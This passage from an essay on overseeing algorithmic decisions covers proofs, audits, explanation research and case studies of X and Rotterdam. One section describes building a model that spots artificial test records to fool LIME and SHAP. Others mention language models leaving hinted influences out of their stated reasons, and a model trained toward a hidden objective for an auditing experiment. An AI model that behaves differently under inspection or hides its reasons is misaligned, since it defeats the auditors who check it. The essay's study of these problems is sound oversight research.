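Opening the total still reveals information, because three applicants with sufficiently different records could compare their totals and solve for all the weights. To prevent this, the lender can leave the total sealed and prove only that it is below 10, which takes a more complex proof. Even then, somebody who collected enough acceptances and refusals could roughly reconstruct such a simple rule, because a proof cannot hide what the decisions reveal.

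### What the proof establishes

If the law required a proof with every decision, a clerk who accepted a favoured customer with a score of 8 could not produce one, and the lender could not rewrite its rule to exclude an applicant it disliked. Commitments might also have helped the Austrian customer. If Dun & Bradstreet had committed to each rating when issuing it, a court could have opened the commitment and seen that the score the company sent her did not match its real rating.

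The same tools can show a taxpayer that the tax office picked her at random. Kroll and colleagues would have the office commit to a secret number before it receives any returns. A program would later combine that number with one from a public draw and the taxpayer's identification number to determine whether to inspect her. The office cannot steer the result because it fixed its number before the draw, and it can prove that it followed the calculation. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* extends the approach to secret surveillance orders in American courts. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they do, prove that their actions are consistent, and compute overall statistics without alerting any suspect.

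However, such a proof does not show that the rule is fair, as Kroll and colleagues stress. A formula that took four points off every widow's score would pass every check. A refusal based on the missed payment that the applicant's bank reported by mistake would pass too, because the proof covers the calculation and not the accuracy of the data. The proof also gives the applicant no reasons, so a lender that supplied a proof would still owe her the explanation that the Court of Justice requires.

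A lender can prove some further facts about a sealed rule, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her sex had been different. *FairZK* (2025) proves a measure of fairness for a secret model, which took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Such a proof is useful only if the measure is a good one. A model that never receives an applicant's sex will always give the same score when only her sex is changed, yet it may still refuse many women because it relies on something that stands in for sex. Somebody also has to choose between measures that no imperfect model can satisfy together, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

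### The cost of proofs for large models

Proofs for a formula with three weights take very little computation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a more ambitious system that proves facts about how a company trained its model. It works only for logistic regression, a standard method that scores people with a weighted sum much like the lender's.

Proofs are far harder to produce for large models. A proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network, using exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers, whereas AI chips specialise in fast, approximate arithmetic. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected developers' reports of the resources these systems require. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

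| What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One run over a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | Just under 15 minutes |
| One step of additional training | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| Performance on 512 tokens that an auditor chose | 13 billion | About 2 minutes |
| Writing text | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
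| Writing text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

The hardware and the level of security vary, so the figures are not directly comparable. Checking a finished proof usually takes seconds at most.

A lender whose 13-billion-weight model reads an application and returns one score would need to prove one run for each applicant. A single chip could prove about a hundred runs a day, which might be enough for a mortgage lender but not for a company that approves card payments. Written answers take more work to prove because the model runs again for every new token. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model of this size would take 18 days, and computing the commitments another 23. The second figure looks too high, since a company can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment.

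Newer systems save time by proving a whole answer together. The start-up Attestable announced the 31-billion-weight figure in August 2026. At 53 tokens a second, the same 2,000-token answer would take 38 seconds. The system handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens and rounds part of the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. But *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the evidence by the IT firm noze, reports that Attestable had not said which proof system it uses. A court would need to know that before relying on one of its proofs.

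An overseer who does not need a full proof of every decision has faster options. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor pick a test and obtain a proof of how the committed model performs on it. Proving time rises slowly with model size, and a model with 104 times as many weights took only about eight times as long. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks the values along one path through the network instead of all of them. It takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on a 7-billion-weight model, but one such check can miss tampering off that path. Special chips can also certify which program they ran. They are fast, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

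### Levels of access

Proofs can show an overseer that the lender used a particular rule. To judge whether the rule is good, an auditor has to examine it, and what she can discover depends on what the lender lets her see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor might have.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question she can now answer | Why less access is not enough |
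|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit invented applications and read the results | Does a widow score lower than a married woman with the same record? | The lender's own description may not match what the model does |
| White-box | Examine the weights and the values inside the network, and retrain the model | Does the network work out applicants' religion from their other details? | Her invented applications may not include the cases where this matters |
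| Documents about data and development | Read the training data, design records and internal test results | Did the lender know about a fault and use the model anyway? | Neither outputs nor weights record what the staff knew |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box testing the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the actual system and works regardless of how the system is built. But it is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one application in a million, an auditor who submits ten thousand at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an application are most likely to trigger a fault and test those first.

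White-box access also helps an auditor who wants evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations that show no flattery. With white-box access, she can also try to predict each user's politics from the values inside the network. If she cannot, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter those views. This is not proof, because a better prediction method might succeed, but it is evidence about conversations she never tested.

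Documents cannot replace the model itself as evidence. *Auditing AI* points out that the same training procedure can produce vastly different models, so a reader can learn little about the model in use from a description of the procedure. The description is useful for tracing a known fault to its cause, which is also why de Laat wanted overseers to see how an organisation collected its data.

Companies fear that auditors will leak their weights. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run tests on the company's own computers without being able to copy anything, or work in a secure room on its premises. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 nuclear inspectors. They also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Their case for deeper access is persuasive when a hidden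 fault could do great harm. For a lender with a three-term formula, black-box tests and a look at the records would probably be enough.

### What makes an audit strong

An audit's usefulness depends on the auditor's access, independence and methods, according to Diakopoulos (2026) in *Auditing AI Behavior*, and he thinks policy has to secure all three. He also insists that audits do not guarantee accountability, because a regulator, a court or a citizens' group still has to understand and use the information an audit produces.

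For Diakopoulos, whether a company's own employees can audit its models depends on how much power and independence their unit has. If the team that built the lender's model also checks it, he would call the result an evaluation, not an audit. The term "audit" needs a limit like this because, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found, laws and policies use it for anything from a company's self-assessment to a rigorous outside review.

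The access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to find out. She needs a chatbot's weights to test whether someone could remove its safeguards by retraining it, but access to staff and files to learn how a lender treats complaints. She may also need access to more than one company, because the company deploying a system often uses a model developed by another.

Good methods make an audit's findings hard to dispute. Diakopoulos prefers records donated by real users over records of simulated users, because they show what people actually experienced. An auditor should also state which questions she asked, what thresholds she applied and where her data were weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) adds that she should say which version of the system she examined. That version may not be the one in use. Kroll and colleagues report, for example, that American election officials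 have sometimes run updated voting software in place of the certified version. A cryptographic commitment to the certified version would have made the switch easy to detect.

An audit can be strong in all these ways and still miss the main problem if the auditor simply accepts the system's goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately could have approved it. Cofone and Strandburg's advice to disclose what a model predicts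 would help, because a patient group does not need access to the weights to object to using cost as a measure of need.

### Liability for results

Some people would leave the model closed even to auditors and make the lender pay for any harm it does. The law already treats some dangerous activities this way. In much of the United States, a firm that uses explosives to clear a site must pay for damage to nearby houses even if it was careful, so the court need not decide whether its methods were reasonable. The firm knows more about explosives than a judge does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge to prevent damage.

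Suppose a fault in the lender's model turns away 1,000 reliable borrowers a year, costing each €300. If the lender had to compensate them, it would have a reason to spend up to €300,000 a year finding the fault. It could hire auditors, switch to a simpler model or try a method no regulator has thought of. Like London's argument from medicine, this approach judges a system by how well it works and avoids the dispute over what counts as an explanation.

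Liability works best when victims can recognise the harm. A patient whose melanoma the software missed will probably find out, and a laboratory can confirm the error. A rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid, and few people would sue over €300. Discrimination shows up only in records of many cases, so liability in lending depends on the records its supporters hoped to do without.

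Courts can make such records easier to get. Casper and colleagues note that liability rules may require a company to disclose evidence to people who claim damages. They cite two European measures, but the European Commission has since withdrawn one, the proposed AI Liability Directive. Kroll and colleagues point to an American rule that lets a court presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to a party that deliberately failed to preserve it. A court could apply the same presumption if the lender cannot open its commitment. This would give the lender a strong reason to keep its formula and key safe, even if it expected the formula to be embarrassing.

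### Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect

Confidential inspection lets fewer people examine a system than publication does, so much depends on whether those people are free to criticise it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares AI audits with audits of companies' environmental and social claims, where companies have compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them.

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees as well as audit fees. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and Casper and colleagues cite the act's rules on auditor independence as a precedent for AI. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, also draw on financial auditing and want governments to require AI audits by professional auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023)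 recommends mandatory independent audits, disclosure of the key findings and possibly accreditation for auditors. These reforms would reduce the conflict without removing it, since companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. A regulator could go further by assigning an auditor to the lender and charging the lender for the audit.

Auditors can also lose their independence by becoming friends with the staff they audit. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, had the same worry about auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays. But Chiodo also said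 that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors therefore have to learn from staff without becoming too close to them to report what they find. Rotating auditors between companies would help, though each new auditor would have to get to know the company from the beginning.

When inspections are secret, the public also cannot tell whether a clean result came from a thorough inspection or a superficial one. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could remove material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, though not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects politics and commerce to shape the redactions anyway. Her objection is very strong if the company also decides what the regulator sees, but weaker if the regulator gets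 the full report and settles disputes over the public version. The public version should at least list what the auditor examined and what the company refused to show.

Critics also doubt that people need more auditing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that audits may entrench technology companies' power and distract from more structural remedies, and notes that those companies are taking the lead in AI auditing. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, makes the milder point that badly designed schemes could protect AI companies more than people, and gives New York City's narrow law on hiring tools as an example. These are good reasons for someone other than the industry to write the audit standards. They also show that an audit is the wrong way to decide whether a welfare office should use a model at all, since those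 standards are usually written on the assumption that it should.

### Deployers without evidence

An inspector can examine only the records that someone has kept. A lender that buys its model from another company may be legally responsible for refusing a loan but unable to reconstruct how the decision was made. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes how one decision can involve a model's developer, a cloud provider, a software supplier and the lender's own rules. The lender's software often records the model's inputs and outputs, but it may not record the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold in force. A supplier may also have replaced the model between a test and a later refusal.

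Even the basic records may not exist. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service, through which companies use other developers' models, does not log these exchanges unless the customer turns on logging. A log also cannot show which weights produced an answer. Xia and colleagues mention the risk that a provider will secretly substitute a smaller, cheaper model for the one it advertises, and the lender could not easily detect this.

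This objection weakens the case for holding the deployer solely responsible, but not the case for inspection. The lender could buy only from suppliers that keep records of each version and agree to open them to a regulator. The law could also place this duty directly on suppliers, which would be fairer to small lenders with little bargaining power. Zero-knowledge proofs are especially useful here because a supplier could prove to the lender that it ran the promised model without revealing the weights. Testing would still be needed to find out whether that model was suitable for lending.

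### What record-keeping does to organisations

Keeping more records means recording more of what people do, and people behave differently when they know someone will check the record. *Accountability Capture* studies this effect. It takes its central idea from Philip Agre, who argued in the 1990s that tracking work by computer changes the work. Managers first reorganise it into steps a computer can record, and employees then adapt to the recording. Keeping records for an auditor or regulator can reshape an organisation in the same way.

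The study gives the example of software that monitors office attendance. An employer that must justify dismissals needs evidence, so it counts how often people tap their entry cards. Some employees respond by tapping in, having a coffee and leaving. Amazon began requiring visits of at least two hours, which means recording departures as well as arrivals. Records that were supposed to make the employer accountable now let it monitor its staff more closely.

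*Accountability Capture* also surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, often by taking more care, but 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The sample was small, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and people who design such systems may not hear about all the evasion, so the survey is better evidence that these effects occur than of how common they are.

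Requiring the lender to commit to its records every evening would help against one of these tricks, because nobody could then alter the records before an audit without leaving a mismatch. But a clerk could still enter false information, or stop making exceptions for deserving borrowers because each exception requires a written justification. Nguyen feared that experts who answer to the public would abandon reasons they could not easily explain, and a confidential inspector who knows little about lending could have the same effect on the clerk. An inspector who knew lending well enough to recognise a sensible exception might have friends at the company and be less impartial as a result.

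## Whether people who can see inside a system judge it better

Supporters of publication and supporters of confidential inspection both assume that someone who can see inside a system will judge it better than someone who sees only its outputs. Critics of total visibility doubt this, and experimenters have been testing it since the late 2010s. The answer depends partly on the judgement being made. A lender's clerk decides whether to follow the model's recommendation about one applicant, while an inspector decides whether the lender should be using the model at all. Most experiments have put people in the clerk's position, although the debate about oversight mainly concerns inspectors.

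### Estimating prices with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, mostly with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and those with a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either only its prediction or also how it weighted each feature. The visible two-feature version showed that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

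The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used real apartments from Manhattan's Upper West Side. After ten practice rounds that revealed the true prices, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new apartments, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the small visible model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

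The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was meant to test whether participants would catch a bad prediction. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, far more than a buyer would pay for them. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who could not. On a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one, and seeing the weights made the estimates even worse. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

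Murray-Rust and colleagues reasonably cite this research as evidence that clear models fail to improve people's decisions, but the damage to error-catching was easy to prevent. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before learning that there would be a model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the weights again made people without the message worse at catching the model's mistake, but made no significant difference to those who had it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who are busy with the numbers overlook what is odd about the case. A lender could guard against this by having clerks record their own view of an application before they see the score.

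The researchers also used the visible weights themselves to design the trap. They saw that the model valued bathrooms too highly and invented an apartment that exploited this. They note that a black box would have made such analysis harder. So the weights that distracted people pricing a single apartment helped experts find the model's weakness. This is only one example, and the experts had built the model themselves, but it suggests that information that hinders people using a model may help people inspecting it.

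### Later evidence on explanations

Newer studies mostly test after-the-fact explanations rather than models whose workings people can see. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) is an exception. People who saw how the model worked made errors about 6% smaller on average than people who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to an AI system's advice improved decisions only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Explanations that listed the important features, gave a counterfactual or showed similar cases did not differ significantly in their effect.

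Explanations can help in some settings and harm in others, even when their average effect is small. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies of clinicians' performance and found that explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that explanations helped dermatologists no more than plain advice did, but that dermatologists became 3 percentage points more accurate when the doctor and the AI judged each case independently. By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

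Critics worry most that an explanation makes bad advice more convincing. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments, which found that transparency reduced errors and saved time but might also make people rely too much on a model when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), however, explanations made people 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and did not measurably reduce their willingness to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

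One reason for the mixed results may be that explanations differ in how much they add to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments on two tasks. When people had to detect deceptive text, which is hard to do unaided, all three kinds of explanation helped. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, explanations added little to what they could see for themselves and hardly helped. By the same reasoning, a clerk who has already noticed a missed payment in the file will learn little from hearing that it lowered the score.

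People may also need to find out afterwards whether the AI's advice was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but never learned the correct answers, the pair did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When they got both, the pair tended to do better by a similar amount, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways.

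If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is a bad setting for explanations. Loans take years to repay, and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A clerk could read thousands of explanations without learning which ones to distrust. A member of the public who reads about the model in a newspaper gets even less feedback.

### Explanations that hide what a model does

A company may also have designed its model to fool the after-the-fact explanations an inspector relies on. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this to two popular explanation methods. LIME explains a decision by making many altered copies of the person's record, running the model on them and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. A detail gets a large weight if changing it often changes the answer. SHAP uses different mathematics but also runs the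 model on altered records.

The weakness is that altered records look artificial. The version of LIME in the experiments adds a random amount to every number in a record, so one missed payment may become 0.3 in one altered record and 1.8 in another. A program can learn to recognise such records. Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real people purely by race but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever it detected an altered record.

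They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS dispute. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set, although race had determined the outcome. In one typical case, the weight on race went from −0.42 before the deception to zero after it. The deception worked less well on SHAP, but it still moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants. The model built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real defendants as the openly racist model, and the one built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time.

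A regulator should therefore not clear a model because its explanations look harmless, at least if the company had any reason to cheat. But the examiners in this experiment had only black-box access. An inspector with the code would have found a component that detected artificial records, and might have asked what it was for. Even without the code, she could have caught this model by counting its decisions by race, since it flagged every Black defendant and nobody else. A subtler bias would be harder to spot in the totals. The result is a strong objection to relying on such explanations, but if anything it supports letting inspectors see more.

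Methods have improved somewhat since then. Slack and colleagues noted that a model designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an inspector could use both. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. But language models have a similar problem even when nobody is cheating. Chen and colleagues found that the models' written reasons often leave out hints that changed their answers. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged such hints about half the time. Instructing them to be open about hints raised this to 86%, but it also cut the share of correct answers from 44% to 28%, and the models followed the hints more often.

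Companies can also write explanations that make people like a model without helping them understand it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) showed people a biased model with different amounts of persuasive padding in its explanations, and found that the padding led to unjustified support for the model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written to persuade did not improve decisions, and fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw these explanations than when they saw only its prediction.

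People do better when someone tells them what is wrong. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people without relevant expertise made parole decisions with an AI's help. Their decisions were fairer when a chart showed them the AI's ethnic bias, measured against an outside standard. The sample is small, but the result is plausible, because the chart gave people a conclusion they would otherwise have had to work out. An inspector would first have to measure the bias, though.

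### X's ranking code

Two disclosures show what outsiders can learn when they examine a system themselves. On 31 March 2023 Twitter (now X) published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and thought the most important revelation was the formula for ranking posts, which no major platform had published before. Learned models estimated how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it and so on. The formula multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites an early analysis which found that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A 1% chance of a reply therefore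 raised a post's score more than a 20% chance of a like. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four.

Narayanan pointed out that the code did not include the formula's weights, which Twitter changed too often to keep there and had to publish separately. The trained models and the data were missing too. Without them, nobody could run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular post, or how many more people saw a subscriber's posts.

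X updated the code in September 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer audited the new version. They traced each decision back from the finished timeline through about 615,000 lines of code and found 13 places where the running code depended on something X had not released, such as a model, a list or a setting. The public code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero, and X supplies the real values from elsewhere. X had also added Grok, its own language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality. The code shows what the system does with these labels but not how Grok assigns them.

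A system can become harder to understand even as its owner publishes more code, as the treatment of paying subscribers shows. In 2023 a reader could see the multiplier that boosted subscribers' posts. By 2025 the explicit boost no longer ran, but the ranking model received each author's subscriber status as an input. That input might raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect, and only someone with the model could tell which. Similarly, the lender in the earlier example made its decisions harder for the applicant to understand when it replaced a formula with a network.

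X then published a rewritten system in January 2026. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found it even less informative. X said it had left out the interaction weights, which Twitter had published in 2023, "for security reasons", and the release also lacked the training data and the trained model. A model similar to Grok now predicted how each user would respond to a post. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, contrasted this with the earlier system, which he said calculated scores from numbers of likes and shares. Narayanan's account suggests the change was smaller, since the 2023 system already relied on learned predictions. But the surrounding code reveals less as a network determines more of the ranking, and John Thickstun of Cornell University said that even X's own engineers were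 losing sight of how the system decides.

People drew conclusions despite the missing information. One post about the January code, with more than 350,000 views, announced that X "will reward people who conversate". Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could infer such strategies from what X had released. Experts can make mistakes too. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 system no longer used, and they say they would have reported some of these as live mechanisms if they had not checked.

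Changes to the algorithm are also difficult to keep up with. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the original repository after its first release.

Much of what researchers know about the effects of X's ranking comes from its outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study by Twitter, which found that the ranking amplified mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in six of the seven countries covered. They also cite a randomised experiment, which found that ranking by engagement amplified hostile posts about opposing groups. Neither result required anyone to publish code. Published code mainly helps researchers decide what to ask next. For example, researchers who have seen in the code that the model receives subscriber status can ask X to score the same posts with that input switched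 on and off, a test they might not otherwise think of.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam disclosed much more. From 2017 the Dutch city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The city could investigate those with the highest scores, in some cases by sending officials to their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a city alderman said there was no bias in the algorithm's inputs or outputs.

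Lighthouse Reports (2023), a newsroom that investigated Rotterdam's model with WIRED, had made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a complete model. It first provided the training code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists, and later the trained model itself. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data. But it sent charts summarising the data as a web page, and the journalists found the underlying records, without names, in the page's source code. The city later admitted that disclosing them was a mistake.

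The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, and tracing one score by hand would have meant answering up to nine questions in each tree, or as many as 4,500 in all. The journalists ran the model instead. For example, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Since nothing else differed, any gap had to come from how the model treated sex.

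| What the journalists wanted to know | What they found | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does being a woman raise the score? | Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to be flagged | The model and realistic records |
| Does poor Dutch raise it? | People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch | The model and realistic records |
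| Did the model learn from enough young people? | It had 52 examples under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880 | The training data |
| Does the model work? | It was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random | The city's own test results |
| Had the city checked for bias? | Its code included a test for bias, which the city confirmed it had not used | The code, and an answer from the city |
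| Were women who were flagged less likely to have broken the rules than men who were flagged? | Unknown | Records of who had broken them, which the city withheld |

These findings are far more specific than anything outsiders have learned from X's code. The shortage of young people matters especially because age was the most important input and being young raised the score. The performance figure is also damaging. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, often unintentionally. If the rate among people the model selected was half as high again, roughly two in three of them had done nothing wrong.

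Yet reading the inside of the model contributed little. To test for differences by sex and language, the journalists needed only realistic records and black-box access, meaning the ability to submit those records and see the scores. The city could have offered that access through a web form. The rest of the findings came from data and documents. Lighthouse Reports lacked data on who had actually broken the rules, so it could show that the model treated groups differently but not whether it was wrong more often about some of them.

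The city suspended the model in mid-2021, more than a year before it agreed to give the journalists access and almost two years before they published their findings. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the suspension came after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias, which it could not remove. Auditors and staff had therefore identified the main problem before the journalists examined the model. The journalists added precise measurements and made them public, and the city accepted their overall findings.

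### Reading the weights, with and without AI

Neither case shows much about what an expert could learn by reading weights directly, because X withheld them and the journalists did not need to read them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network do, and have had some success with parts of large models. In March 2025, Anthropic traced some of the steps by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, and found that it chose a rhyme before writing the line leading up to it. Anthropic said that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. An inspector could use such methods to find leads, but not to certify that a network has no faults beyond those she finds. For example, she could look for a group of units that responds to widowhood, and then test whether changing those units alters the scores.

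A large network has too many internal features for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the labels and then score how well they fit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that these scores depend mainly on how researchers set up the process. Two inspectors could therefore give the same label very different scores, which makes it hard for an outsider to know how far to trust it.

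AI tools are already more helpful with ordinary code. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about fifteen weeks of full-time work to read X's repository once. Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to find definitions and trace references across files, then checked every claim against the code themselves. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. Tools like these should make audits of source code more common.

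AI tools help most with lack of skill, one of the sources of opacity that Burrell distinguished. An applicant who cannot read a program can ask a chatbot what the program does. But Bekavac and Mayer's audit does not show that a beginner could have done the same work, because they are researchers who could tell when the model had made a mistake. No tool can recover a ranking weight that X has not published. AI therefore makes publication more useful when the published material is complete, and strengthens the case for giving inspectors any missing parts.

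### An experiment with inspectors

An Anthropic experiment from March 2025 closely resembled an inspector's job. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The result supports giving inspectors deeper access, but only one team lacked that access, so chance or skill could explain the difference. It is also unclear whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

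A study that settled the question would separate them. Researchers could train a set of lending models and plant a known fault in most of them, such as a penalty for widows or a device that recognises test cases. They would leave the others sound, because an auditor who condemns every model will never miss a fault. They would then assign professional auditors at random to one of four levels of access:

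1. submitting applications and seeing the scores;
2. the same, plus the code;
3. the same, plus the weights;
4. the same, plus the training data and development records.

Every team would have the same time and budget, and half the teams at each level would have AI tools. The researchers would count the faults each team found, the sound models it wrongly judged faulty, and how often it could identify a fault's cause. They would need about ninety audits of faulty models at each level to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%. They should test simple formulas as well as neural networks, since Rudin's argument for interpretable models implies that seeing inside should help much more with the formulas. A separate group of journalists and volunteers, working only from published files, would show how much of the benefit depends on professional skill.

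If auditors with a lender's model weights found no more faults than auditors who could only submit applications, oversight would be little reason to publish the weights. If auditors found more faults only when they had the training data, inspectors would benefit most from seeing borrowers' records, which the lender cannot safely publish.

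## Whether published information leads to consequences

An auditor can find a fault without anyone being held to account for it. Experiments have mostly tested the third of the five links between disclosure and consequence, whether people understand what they see. Evidence on the other links comes from individual cases. Governments in New York and Canada required or published a good deal of information, but little seems to have followed. Several makers of facial-analysis software and the city of Amsterdam did change course, each after a test measured a specific fault.

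### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or promotion, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

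The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 150 women, and sends 100 of the men and 54 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. The ratio would have reached 0.8 if the tool had sent 60 women on to an interview.

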